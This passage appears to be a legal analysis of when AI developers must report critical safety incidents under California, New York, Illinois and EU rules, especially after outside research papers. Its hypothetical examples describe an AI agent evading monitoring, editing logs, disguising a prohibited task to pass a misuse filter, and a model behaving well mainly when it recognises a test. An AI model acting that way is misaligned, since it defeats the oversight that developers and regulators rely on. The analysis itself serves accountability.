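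SB 1047's drafters evidently thought that a developer could have grounds for a reasonable belief before it learned of an incident, since otherwise the second trigger would have added nothing. SB 53 has a single trigger, and "discovering" an incident is closer to learning of it than to having grounds for a belief. If the preprint was detailed and credible, it might have started SB 1047's reporting period on March 3, but it probably would not start SB 53's.

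SB 1047 also gives little support to the constructive-knowledge reading. Even its looser trigger would have applied only if the developer had learned the relevant facts, not if it had carelessly missed them.

A vetoed bill is weak evidence of what lawmakers meant a year later, so these inferences are limited. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis from September of that year, quotes Newsom's veto message at length. In the quoted passages, Newsom objects to the vetoed bill's focus on the largest models and its disregard of where people use them, but he does not mention the reporting trigger. So there is no good reason to think lawmakers dropped the reasonable-belief wording to satisfy him.

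The two bills also define incidents differently. Under SB 1047, an incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model acted on its own rather than at a user's request. Evidence of increased risk is often incomplete, so a reasonable-belief trigger is a natural choice. Three of SB 53's four categories require actual harm, which is usually easier to confirm. The fourth, deception, raises much the same difficulty as SB 1047's definition.

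The committee's description of SB 53's deadline does not settle what counts as discovering an incident. Its September analysis gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident in one place and 15 days from discovering it in another. The first conflicts with the enacted text. The analysis also gives "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of when to alert law enforcement, which suggests that the committee had an actual finding in mind.

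### Data breaches and hospital incidents

California's data-breach law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, requires businesses to tell Californians about a breach of their personal data after its "discovery or notification". Since January 2026, businesses have generally had 30 days to do so.

People often discover things by being told about them, so "discovering" on its own can include what a developer hears from outsiders. A developer might argue otherwise because that statute lists notification separately. But the separate listing probably exists because the same section requires companies that hold data for others to notify the data's owner of a breach, and that notice can start the owner's deadline. No one has a similar duty to notify an AI developer. The better inference is that receiving a paper starts the 15 days under SB 53 only if the paper gives the developer knowledge.

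The data-breach law covers information that an unauthorised person took or is "reasonably believed" to have taken, so a business may have to notify people before it is sure that anyone took their data. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has no such wording, which further limits the comparison.

California's rule for hospitals is closer in structure. According to CounselStack, a hospital must report an adverse event, such as surgery on the wrong body part, within five days after the event "has been detected", with a separate rule for urgent threats. "Detected" also suggests that someone has noticed the event. But hospital staff are normally present when an adverse event happens, whereas an AI developer may be far from the customer whose agent misbehaved.

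### Time limits for lawsuits

California's discovery rule is the best support for the constructive-knowledge reading. A person normally has a fixed time after an injury to sue. The discovery rule delays the start of that period until the person discovers, or has reason to discover, that they have a claim.

In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. By 1978 the plaintiff suspected that the drug had harmed her and that someone was at fault, but she did not sue until 1981. The California Supreme Court held that she sued too late because her suspicion had started the one-year limit, even though she didn't know which company had made the drug. If the same rule applied to a developer, it would be on notice from March 3, when its researcher read a credible paper.

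In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), however, the court held that a patient's time to sue the manufacturer of a surgical stapler could start later if a reasonable investigation would not have revealed the problem with the stapler earlier. She had sued her surgeon after a gastric bypass and learned during that case that the stapler might have malfunctioned. On that approach, a developer that promptly searched its logs but couldn't confirm the preprint's claim until April would not be late merely because it had been suspicious in March.

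The discovery rule may not carry over to a reporting duty. It gives plaintiffs extra time by delaying the start of a period that would otherwise begin with the injury, so it is reasonable to expect diligence from them in return. SB 53's reporting period starts at discovery, so developers get no such extension. They also have much less time. A plaintiff with a year to sue can investigate after becoming suspicious, but 15 days may not be enough for a developer to reconstruct what an agent did on a customer's systems.

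California's statutes also use inconsistent wording. The time limit for medical negligence claims runs from when the plaintiff "discovers, or through the use of reasonable diligence should have discovered" the injury. The "should have discovered" clause would be unnecessary if "discovers" always included what a person should have discovered. But the time limit for fraud claims refers only to "discovery" of the facts, and courts still apply inquiry notice to it. An Attorney General who wanted to rely on constructive knowledge under SB 53 would probably start with the fraud cases.

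### The federal health-privacy rule

Federal law gives hospitals and health insurers at most 60 days from discovery to tell patients about a breach of their health information. The rule, 45 CFR 164.404, treats them as having discovered a breach on the first day they knew about it or would have known with reasonable diligence.

The federal health rule explicitly includes constructive knowledge, and California's lawmakers could have copied it. They didn't, which is some evidence against reading constructive knowledge into SB 53. However, federal regulators wrote the health rule for a different purpose, and drafters sometimes spell out what a word already means to avoid disputes. Diligence is also easier to define for a hospital, which mostly has to monitor its own records. An AI developer controls its own logs too, but a preprint about its model could appear anywhere.

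### The best reading, and the option to amend

The facts reading fits the text best. It gives "discover" its ordinary meaning and the same meaning each time the verb appears in the subsection. It also explains why the text lacks the words other lawmakers used when they wanted belief or diligence to be enough. But if a developer had ignored a credible paper for months, a court that had to construe the act liberally might well draw on the fraud cases and adopt the constructive-knowledge reading. The conclusion reading is the weakest of the three, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

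According to the committee's September analysis, developers can revise a report if they learn more later, so the first report does not have to be complete. They therefore have less reason to wait until they fully understand an incident. In the example, the engineers have confirmed the behaviour by March 10 but may not know what caused it or how many customers it affected. Those gaps do not justify missing the March 25 deadline.

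Two protections also reduce the risk of filing early. If the first report contains a mistake about catastrophic risk, the exemption for reasonable statements in good faith should protect the developer. The report is exempt from the public records law.

The option to amend does not change when the reporting period starts, though. It applies after an "initial report required by this subdivision", and the act requires reports only for incidents, not suspicions. Filing early also has some disadvantages: the office can pass a report to the federal government, the act has no procedure for withdrawing one, and it lacks the EU Code's provision that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer that has just read an alarming preprint therefore has a strong reason to check its logs at once, but much less reason to file the same day.

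### The 24-hour deadline

The 24-hour duty is also triggered by discovery, but of a different fact, so it can start on a different day. Suppose the engineers confirm the deception on March 10 and find on March 12 that the agent still has access to a hospital's medication pumps. The developer would have to alert an appropriate authority by March 13. Under the committee's interpretation, it would still have to report to the Office of Emergency Services by March 25.

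The conclusion reading is especially hard to defend here, since it would let a developer that knew patients were in danger wait for its lawyers to classify the incident. The developer also doesn't need to know that anyone will be hurt, because it only has to discover a risk. But the risk must come from a critical safety incident, so an unchecked claim in a preprint probably does not start the 24 hours. The developer can still warn the hospital before the 24 hours start.

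## New York: determination and reasonable belief

New York has two reporting triggers, while California has one. Under section 1422(3)(a) of the General Business Law, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of either "a determination" that it has occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. The RAISE Act defines neither phrase. A publication is more likely to set off the reasonable-belief trigger, because that trigger does not require the developer to reach a conclusion.

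### What counts as a determination

The 72 hours probably start when the developer itself determines, or concludes, that an incident has occurred. The act doesn't specify who must make the determination. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's alert, quotes the memo Governor Hochul issued when she signed the first version of the act. She wrote of developers reporting within 72 hours "of having made or reached the determination", which most naturally means their own. Researchers might argue that their own paper was a determination and started the 72 hours on the day it appeared, but this wording makes that argument weak.

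It is less clear how formal a determination has to be. In the earlier example, engineers confirm on March 10, 2027 that the model evaded monitoring, and the lawyers decide on March 20 that the incident meets the statutory definition. If a note in the incident team's log is enough, the determination may have come on March 10. The developer could argue that the engineers had determined only what the model did, not that it was a critical safety incident.

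The phrase closely matches the wording of an older rule from the Department of Financial Services, the financial regulator that houses DIGIT. RadarFirst, a compliance software company, quotes the department's 2017 cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500.17, as requiring regulated firms to report certain events within "72 hours from a determination" that one had occurred. The current wording is 72 hours "after determining", according to Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agents. DIGIT may well read "determination" as its parent department does.

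The cybersecurity rule has no reasonable-belief trigger, but it requires firms to report "as promptly as possible" and within 72 hours at the latest. It also covers incidents with a reasonable likelihood of materially harming a firm's operations, so a firm can determine that an incident has occurred before it causes any harm. This is rarely possible under the RAISE Act.

### Whether a developer can choose its trigger

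The act joins the two triggers with "or" and does not say which one prevails. Read literally, it might let a developer comply by meeting either deadline, so a developer that took three weeks to reach a determination could still report on time. The act's text gives this reading some support. In the New York State Senate's copy of the bill that produced the final version, section 1428 adds "whichever occurs earlier" to its list of events that require a developer to renew its registration, but section 1422 has no such words.

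The better reading is still that the earlier trigger governs. A developer will almost always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it reaches a determination. If it could wait for the determination, the reasonable-belief trigger would have almost no effect, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless. The developer would also control its own deadline, which is the main objection to the conclusion reading in California.

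### Facts the developer has learned, and whether they suffice

The reasonable-belief trigger depends on which facts the developer has actually learned (the subjective part) and whether those facts would lead a reasonable developer to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred (the objective part).

The 72-hour reporting period can start even if the developer doesn't believe that a reportable incident has occurred. If its head of safety reads a convincing paper and refuses to accept it, or puts it on the agenda for next month's meeting, the period still runs.

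Other laws with similar triggers are less clear on this point. A New York law on cybersecurity incidents, in force since July 2025, gives school districts 72 hours to report an incident once they "reasonably believe" it has occurred, according to the New York State School Boards Association's *New state reporting requirements on cybersecurity incidents in effect* (2025). The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) uses the same wording. On their face, both laws apply only once the organisation has formed a belief, whereas under the RAISE Act it is enough that the organisation had the facts to support one.

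### How much evidence a reasonable belief requires

There is an official explanation of "reasonable belief" under CIRCIA. In a proposed rule from April 2024, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, declined to define the phrase because the answer depends on the facts of each incident. It did give guidance on when it would normally expect an organisation to have a reasonable belief:

- An organisation may first need a preliminary analysis, for example to rule out harmless causes, but this should usually take "hours, not days".
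- The belief will generally form among subject-matter experts rather than executives.
- Reasonable belief is a "much lower threshold" than confirmation, and an organisation should rarely need to finish a long investigation first.

CISA also reasoned that if Congress had wanted the deadline to run from confirmation, it would have said so. That argument is stronger in New York, where lawmakers included a separate trigger for a determination. Reasonable belief must therefore require less than a determination.

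The RAISE Act requires a reasonable belief that an incident *has* occurred, so knowing that one is possible is not enough. By contrast, the US Defense Department's rule covers activities that "may have" occurred, a commentary on JD Supra notes in comparing that rule with CISA's proposal.

CISA's guidance doesn't bind New York, and it could still change. The agency sent its final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The guidance is also written for an organisation examining an attack on itself. An AI developer reading about its model's behaviour on someone else's server may need more than a few hours, although it can check its own monitoring logs quickly.

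### What makes a publication sufficient

No rule lists what a paper must contain. But the trigger requires facts that support a belief in a particular legal event, so a publication is more likely to be sufficient if it:

- identifies the model and version, so that the developer can tell whether the incident involved one of its own frontier models
- includes logs or transcripts, ideally with times or request numbers that the developer can match to its own records
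- describes a method that others can reproduce
- has independent corroboration, for example from the customer whose system the agent was using
- contains facts about every element of the definition of a critical safety incident

If the developer repeats the researchers' steps and the model deceives it again, that shows the model is capable of the behaviour and makes the paper more credible, but it doesn't show that the original incident happened. The repeat test is itself an evaluation designed to elicit deception, which the definition excludes. Corroboration can also mislead, because 50 accounts sharing one thread are only one source.

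The definition is the hardest part to satisfy. A paper might prove that an agent edited its logs without showing whether this subverted the developer's monitoring or materially increased catastrophic risk. But a paper that looks incomplete to an outsider may be enough for the developer, because the trigger covers facts the developer has learned from any source. The developer already knows how its monitoring works and what its own tests showed about the model's dangerous capabilities.

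Suppose the preprint in the example names the model version, publishes timestamped transcripts of the agent disguising a prohibited task to get it past the developer's misuse filter, and quotes the customer confirming what happened. The developer's own risk assessment says the model can carry out serious cyberattacks. A safety researcher who reads the preprint on March 3 has probably learned enough to support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident occurred, perhaps after a few hours spent ruling out a forged transcript. If the transcripts also match a gap in monitoring that the developer had already noticed, even that delay would be hard to justify.

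Suppose instead that she reads a social media post saying that the model "lies to its own safety filter", with no version, date or transcript. The post may be true, but it gives her no facts on which to base a reasonable belief, so it is at most a reason to look into the claim. The table shows how the deadline changes with the evidence.

| What the safety researcher reads on March 3 | When the 72 hours probably start | Report due |
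|---|---|---|
| A detailed paper covering every element | March 3, or March 4 after a short check | March 6 or 7 |
| A credible paper that leaves out whether the model evaded monitoring | March 10, when engineers confirm it from the logs | March 13 |
| An unsupported post | Not until the developer learns more | None yet |

The developer in the middle row might never open the logs. CISA proposed to require organisations to carry out a preliminary analysis as soon as reasonably practicable after becoming aware of an incident. Section 1422 has no equivalent requirement, so a developer may read a credible but incomplete paper, do nothing, and never learn the missing fact. A court might treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge, but it is harder to treat mere neglect that way.

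If a developer reads a convincing paper and files no report, and the incident turns out never to have happened, the developer has probably not broken the law. The duty is to report "any critical safety incident", and the words about reasonable belief only set the deadline. The Attorney General would therefore have to prove that an incident occurred. But a developer that relies on this risks missing the deadline if the paper is right, because the 72 hours began when the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief.

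### Research nobody at the developer has read

If nobody at the developer sees the preprint until June, the 72 hours don't start before then. The incident may be obvious to anyone who reads the paper, but the developer has not yet learned the facts in it. "Reasonable" describes the belief that the known facts would support, and it doesn't bring in facts the developer would have known if it had looked harder. Lawmakers could have covered those facts with a phrase such as "or should have learned", as federal regulators in effect did for breaches of health information.

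The same reasoning applies to the parts of a paper that nobody has read. An employee who reads only the abstract learns that the authors claim an incident occurred, but not what the transcripts in the appendix show.

The main counter-argument is that the act's purpose supports reading "learning" as "should have learned". According to the act's findings, timely reporting is essential to keeping the authorities informed, and safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". But general findings are a weak basis for that reading, and the act lacks California's instruction to courts to construe the law liberally.

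A report that researchers file with DIGIT does not by itself give the developer any facts either. CISA's proposal similarly states that the contents of unauthorised reports by outsiders "will not be imputed to the entity experiencing the incident".

### From the June 2025 bill to the final act

The bill that the Legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also had two triggers. The 72 hours ran from "learning of the safety incident" or from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, much as in California's vetoed SB 1047. A developer can learn of an incident from someone else, so a reliable paper might have set off either trigger.

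Hochul's December memo mentioned only a determination as the trigger for the 72-hour deadline. Some legal commentary did the same, including Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. If the final text had followed the memo, a developer could have read a detailed paper and delayed its deadline by not deciding whether the paper showed a reportable incident.

The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced "learning of" the incident with "a determination" but kept the reasonable-belief trigger, which the governor's memo summarising the agreement had left out. The text contains no explanation for the difference. The memo may have summarised the agreement loosely, or the negotiators may have changed their minds. Keeping the trigger makes it harder to argue that developers can wait for their own determination.

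The amendment also changed what a developer must have reason to believe, though it left the wording of the reasonable-belief trigger nearly the same. The June bill covered the theft of model weights if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A paper reporting that a dangerous model's weights were on a file-sharing site might have given the developer enough facts to start the 72-hour period. Under the final definition, the developer would also need facts suggesting that the theft had resulted in death or bodily injury.

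### The 24-hour duty and DIGIT's power to make rules

New York's 24-hour deadline for warning an appropriate authority starts when the developer "discovers" that an incident has put people in imminent danger. California uses the same word for emergencies. New York lawmakers used different wording in the statute's preceding paragraph, so the meaning of "discovers" is probably closer to actual knowledge than to reasonable belief.

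The 24-hour deadline can therefore start later than the 72-hour one. If the detailed paper also claims that the agent still has access to a hospital's medication pumps, the 72 hours might start on March 3, but the 24 hours might not start until engineers verify the access on March 5. Both would then end on March 6.

Section 1429 allows DIGIT to adopt regulations with additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. DIGIT could, for example, set a time limit for preliminary analysis or require developers to check credible outside claims promptly. A rule that treated developers as having learned information they never read would be harder to defend because it would conflict with the statute's wording.

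### Illinois

Illinois adopted New York's reasonable-belief trigger but not its determination trigger. Section 15(c) of the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same wording as New York's law for the reasonable-belief trigger, including the 72-hour period. The reporting duty applies from January 1, 2027, although large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and arrange audits.

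News coverage of the law was imprecise on this point. Capitol News Illinois (2026), covering the July 6 signing event, described the deadline as 72 hours from "identifying the incident", which would usually start the clock later. WAND's *AI regulation*, a local television report, quotes the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, as saying its provisions "closely mirror" the laws of New York and California. That is true of the definition of an incident, but the 72-hour trigger follows New York's law rather than California's, which uses "discovering".

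Illinois also uses "discovers" for its 24-hour duty, so the two periods can start on different days there too. Ordinary reports in Illinois go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, whereas New York only requires DIGIT to consider passing the reports it receives to the Attorney General. A developer covered by both laws would gain little from persuading a New York court that "or" lets it wait for its own conclusion, because Illinois has no determination trigger and would still require it to report the same incident within 72 hours of having the facts.

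## European Union: becoming aware of a model's involvement

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days for these reports or specify what a provider must know before the duty begins.

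A provider cannot report an incident it doesn't know about, so the duty to report must depend on some knowledge. Providers have a separate duty to keep track of incidents, and ignorance is a much weaker excuse for failing to do that. If a provider learns from a paper about a death that happened a year ago and files a report the next day, it has probably reported without undue delay, but the Commission could still ask why it hadn't found out sooner.

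### The deadlines in Measure 9.3

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, a signatory sends an initial report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, within a period that depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
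| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident", which can be long after it learns of the harm. For example, a blackout might be widely reported in January, and a security company might publish a paper in April showing that an AI agent sent the commands that caused it. The developer of the agent's model has known about the blackout for three months, but its two-day period starts only when it learns that its model was involved.

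These periods are maximums. The commitment that contains them repeats the Act's words "without undue delay". Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory that has all the facts on the second day and files on the fifteenth has met the Code's deadline but may still have breached Article 55. The measure also allows for "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

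### Involvement and cause

Measure 9.3 applies if the model's involvement led to the harm, or if the signatory establishes or suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. The signatory therefore does not have to be certain of the cause, but the reporting period still starts when it becomes aware of the model's involvement.

In the earlier case, a patient died after a chatbot recommended the wrong dose. Suppose the doctors post their paper on March 1, 2027, and a safety researcher at the signatory whose model runs the chatbot reads it on March 2. On March 5, engineers find the conversation in the company's logs, so the signatory now knows that its model was involved. It doesn't know whether the advice killed the patient, who may have ignored it or died of something else, and a pharmacologist might need weeks to find out. But the signatory has good reason to suspect a link, so it can't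 wait for the pharmacologist. If it became aware on March 5, its report is due on March 15.

The wording is harder to apply when the suspicion comes late. Suppose the paper mentions the chatbot only in passing and attributes the death to a hospital error, but a post-mortem on March 22 suggests that the chatbot's advice caused it. The signatory has known since March 5 that the patient used its model. If the advice did cause the death, then on a literal reading the report is already a week overdue on March 22, the first day the signatory had any reason to suspect a link.

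A more sensible reading is that a model's "involvement in the incident" means more than its presence. The signatory would then become aware when it knows that its model took part and has reason to suspect that the model contributed to the harm, so the ten days would start on March 22. A cautious signatory would still file that day and could argue that the exception for exceptional circumstances covers the delay.

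Suspicion is enough only for the causal link. If the signatory doubts that the death occurred, or that the chatbot used its model rather than a competitor's, it may not count as aware at all. New York's law instead applies one standard, reasonable belief, to every element of the incident.

### Initial, intermediate and final reports

The initial report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the material that shows its involvement, the signatory's response, and any actions the signatory recommends to the authorities. Signatories provide this to the best of their knowledge. They can leave the root cause analysis for later, along with any related patterns from their monitoring of the model.

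If a signatory lacks some of the required information, it records the gap in its report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, describes the duty as one to report what is known. In the chatbot example, if the signatory has the conversation and the doctors' account by March 15 but not the patient's medical history, it can file the report and note that the history is missing. Being allowed to file an incomplete report doesn't mean that a signatory becomes aware of an incident by reading an unverified claim.

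After the initial report, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report, which includes the root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If the signatory filed the initial report on March 15 and resolved the incident on April 22, an intermediate report would be due by April 12 and the final report by June 21.

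A paper may also describe several similar incidents, such as a series of deaths linked to the same chatbot. A signatory can report similar incidents together if they occur within the reporting periods, but it must still meet the deadlines for the first one.

### Tips from outsiders in data-protection law

The Code's glossary does not define "aware". The closest official explanation in EU law comes from data protection. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must notify the regulator of a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, states in its *Guidelines 9/2022* that an organisation is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

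Under the guidelines, when an individual, a media organisation or another source tells an organisation about a possible breach, the organisation may briefly investigate whether one occurred. It does not count as aware during that time. But if the outsider supplies clear evidence, for example by sending back customer data received by mistake, the organisation is aware immediately. An organisation that fails to act promptly on a tip may be treated as having failed to notify if the breach turns out to be real.

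Under this approach, the signatory in the chatbot example became aware on March 5. It had an outside claim on March 2 and needed three days to find the conversation. If nobody had opened the logs until June, the signatory could not count the reporting period from June, because the guidelines allow time only for a short and prompt investigation. The guidelines therefore offer an answer for a case that New York's law leaves open, in which a developer reads a credible but incomplete paper and never looks for the missing fact.

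The approach fits the Code fairly well. Both regimes use "aware", set a short deadline and let an organisation supply details later. act legal also compares the two, but only on the point that filing a report does not automatically lead to sanctions. Requiring "a reasonable degree of certainty" can be compatible with the Code's lower standard of reasonable suspicion, because the two can apply to different facts. An organisation would need reasonable certainty about the incident and the model's involvement, but only reasonable suspicion about the cause.

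An investigation has to be short relative to the reporting deadline. Three days of checking before a two-day deadline starts to run would more than double the time the signatory has to report. If a paper links a model to a serious disruption of a hospital or power grid, the signatory should probably start checking its logs within hours.

When anyone can download a model's weights, the developer has no logs of what happens on other people's computers, so its own records may never confirm that the model was involved. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the paper's evidence, such as the model files and transcripts, establishes the model's involvement with reasonable certainty. If awareness required confirmation from the developer's records, developers of downloadable models would seldom count as aware of an incident.

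A signatory may also know about a finding before the public does. Measure 3.5 protects independent outside evaluators from retaliation if they follow the signatory's published disclosure procedure, among other conditions. That procedure can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days (about six weeks) from when the signatory "is made aware of the findings", which is longer than any of the periods for an initial report. If the findings include clear evidence of a serious incident, the initial report could already be overdue when the paper appears.

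### The draft guidance on Article 73

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents and, unlike Article 55, sets deadlines. Providers must report immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The Code adopts most of this timetable but leaves out widespread infringements and adds the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

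The starting points are also worded differently, but they are probably close in practice. Article 73 refers to awareness of the serious incident, and the Code refers to awareness of the model's involvement. A serious incident is by definition an incident or malfunction of an AI system, so a provider that knows only that a patient has died does not yet know of a serious incident.

The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* uses the phrase "becomes aware" several times without defining it, but two passages help interpret it. If a provider does not yet know whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible when the two-day reporting period ends, it should submit an initial report, so doubt about irreversibility does not extend the deadline. Under the draft, a provider should also treat a severe, irreversible disruption as a serious incident if it learns that an infrastructure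 operator has reported the disruption under EU cybersecurity law and that the provider's AI system caused it, even though this information came from outside.

The draft bases its examples of serious harm to health on EU guidance for medical devices, MDCG 2023-3. Under that guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware on the day any of its employees or representatives first receives information about a potential serious incident. If the Commission adopted the same rule for AI, the signatory in the chatbot example would become aware on March 2, when its researcher read the paper, and its report would be due on March 12. So far the Commission has not proposed this.

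The guidance does not seem to be final. The European Commission took comments on the draft until November 7, 2025. In January 2026, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) still called for changes, because the draft assumed that a single AI system causes each incident. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter from earlier in 2026, listed guidance on serious incidents among the documents due that year, but no adopted version appears to have been published by early December. The guidance has probably also become less urgent, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

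Even a final version would not directly answer the question for general-purpose models, because the draft excludes them. It refers their providers to three other documents:

- Commitment 9 of the Code, which contains Measure 9.3
- the Commission's guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose models, which the draft describes as explaining how it applies the term "serious incident"
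- the Commission's reporting template

As the draft describes them, the guidelines concern which events are reportable. The template covers the information listed in Commitment 9, which does not include the date the signatory became aware, so a report could be complete without showing that it was on time.

### The best reading of "aware"

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) shows how the Code's other terms might be interpreted. It analyses Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It uses the usual method in EU law, which considers wording, context and purpose, together with proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. No similar report on Commitment 9 appears to exist.

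The wording of Measure 9.3 favours requiring actual knowledge, because a person is normally aware of something only if they know it. The context supports this reading, since other measures apply when signatories have "reasonable grounds to believe" something, and the drafters could have used that phrase here. But *effet utile* and the purposive interpretation called for in the Code's recitals weigh against a reading that lets a signatory avoid its deadline by leaving a credible paper unchecked.

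Proportionality is a reason not to start the reporting period as soon as anyone receives a claim. Developers of popular models receive many complaints and could not check most of them properly within two days. The draft on Article 73 reflects a similar concern by describing the focus on serious incidents as a filter that spares authorities reports they don't need to act on.

The data-protection approach accounts for all these points. It requires real knowledge and allows time for a check, but doesn't let a company delay the check indefinitely. It is probably the best reading of Measure 9.3, although the Data Protection Board has no authority over the AI Act. The Code must also be interpreted in line with any AI Office guidance, so the Office could adopt a different rule.

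The AI Office discusses implementation with signatories in a taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July 2026 meeting covered how analysing a model's use after release can support monitoring, but does not mention any discussion of awareness.

Past practice also offers little guidance. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about its agents' activity on a German wiki. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a post on a training company's blog, the Commission did not say when the report arrived or which provision it was filed under. Outsiders therefore can't tell when the reporting period began or whether OpenAI met the deadline.

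### Research that undermines a Model Report

A signatory may have to update its Model Report because of a paper that describes no incident. Signatories give this report to the AI Office before releasing a model, and it explains in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined".

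Research can undermine the justification in several ways. One of the Code's examples is a development that materially undermines the "external validity" of the signatory's tests, meaning how well the results predict behaviour outside the test. Suppose a Model Report relies on tests in which the model almost never deceived anyone, and a university group shows that the model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test. No serious incident has occurred, but the justification now rests on tests that may predict little about the model's behaviour in real use. Findings about elicited behaviour almost never qualify as incidents, but they can matter a great deal to whether the justification still holds.

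Another example in the Code depends on the signatory's own Model Report, which must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the report says the justification would fail if users could bypass the model's safeguards against biological weapons, a paper showing a reliable way to bypass them would meet that condition. The signatory could still argue that the method works only on an older version, or that the model knows too little biology for the safeguards to matter.

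A paper about another company's model can also prompt an update, because the grounds for one include serious incidents and near misses involving "a similar model". A model is similar if the signatory assumes from the available information that its capabilities and tendencies are materially the same. The duty to report incidents, however, covers only the signatory's own models.

The timing rules are looser than those for incidents. A signatory should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", which the measure doesn't define, after becoming aware of the grounds for it. It should then give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it internally. The signatory must carry out a full assessment of the model's systemic risks, but can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. If the signatory finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, it may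 have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

Signatories must also update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Waiting for the next scheduled update to address a paper could be reasonable if it is two weeks away, but would be hard to defend if that update is five months away and the paper concerns a model's help with biological weapons.

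### Providers that have not signed the Code

*GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories to the Code earlier in 2026. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Article 55 also binds providers outside the Code, but it sets no fixed deadline and no awareness trigger.

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Providers that follow the standard will be presumed to comply. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggested that providers that have not signed the Code could compare their own measures with the Code's, and warned that these providers might receive more requests for information.

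Suppose a non-signatory reads the paper about the chatbot on March 2, finds the conversation on March 5 and files a report on March 25. A signatory filing that day would have been ten days late. The non-signatory has no fixed deadline, so the Commission would have to show that the delay was "undue". It would probably cite the Code's 10-day limit for a death and the same limit in Article 73, which is the stronger comparison because it is legislation. The provider could reply that lawmakers put deadlines in Article 73 but not in Article 55. It would have a reasonable defence if it spent the 20 days after finding the conversation investigating whether the advice had contributed to the death, because Article 55 doesn't say that suspecting a causal link is enough. It probably would not have one if it was just waiting to discuss the paper at a monthly meeting.

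The Commission can fine providers for infringing the Act. Missing a deadline in the voluntary Code is not automatically an infringement, but a signatory that relies on the Code to demonstrate compliance would find it hard to explain why a delay the Code does not allow was not undue.

Non-signatories are not bound by Measure 7.6 either, but they must still assess and mitigate their models' systemic risks and keep their technical documentation up to date. A paper that discredits a provider's safety tests is relevant to both duties.

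To enforce these obligations, the Commission can demand documents from a provider under Article 91, including records of when staff first saw a paper. It can also fine the provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, and that some concerned how models are monitored after release.

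Some people outside the Commission can also alert it to a late report. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes one channel for companies that build on another provider's model and suspect a breach of Articles 53 to 55, and an anonymous channel for people with professional ties to a provider. In the chatbot example, the company that runs the chatbot could use the channel for companies, and an engineer whose manager ignored the paper could use the anonymous one. The doctors who wrote the paper could use neither, and the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover model providers' obligations.

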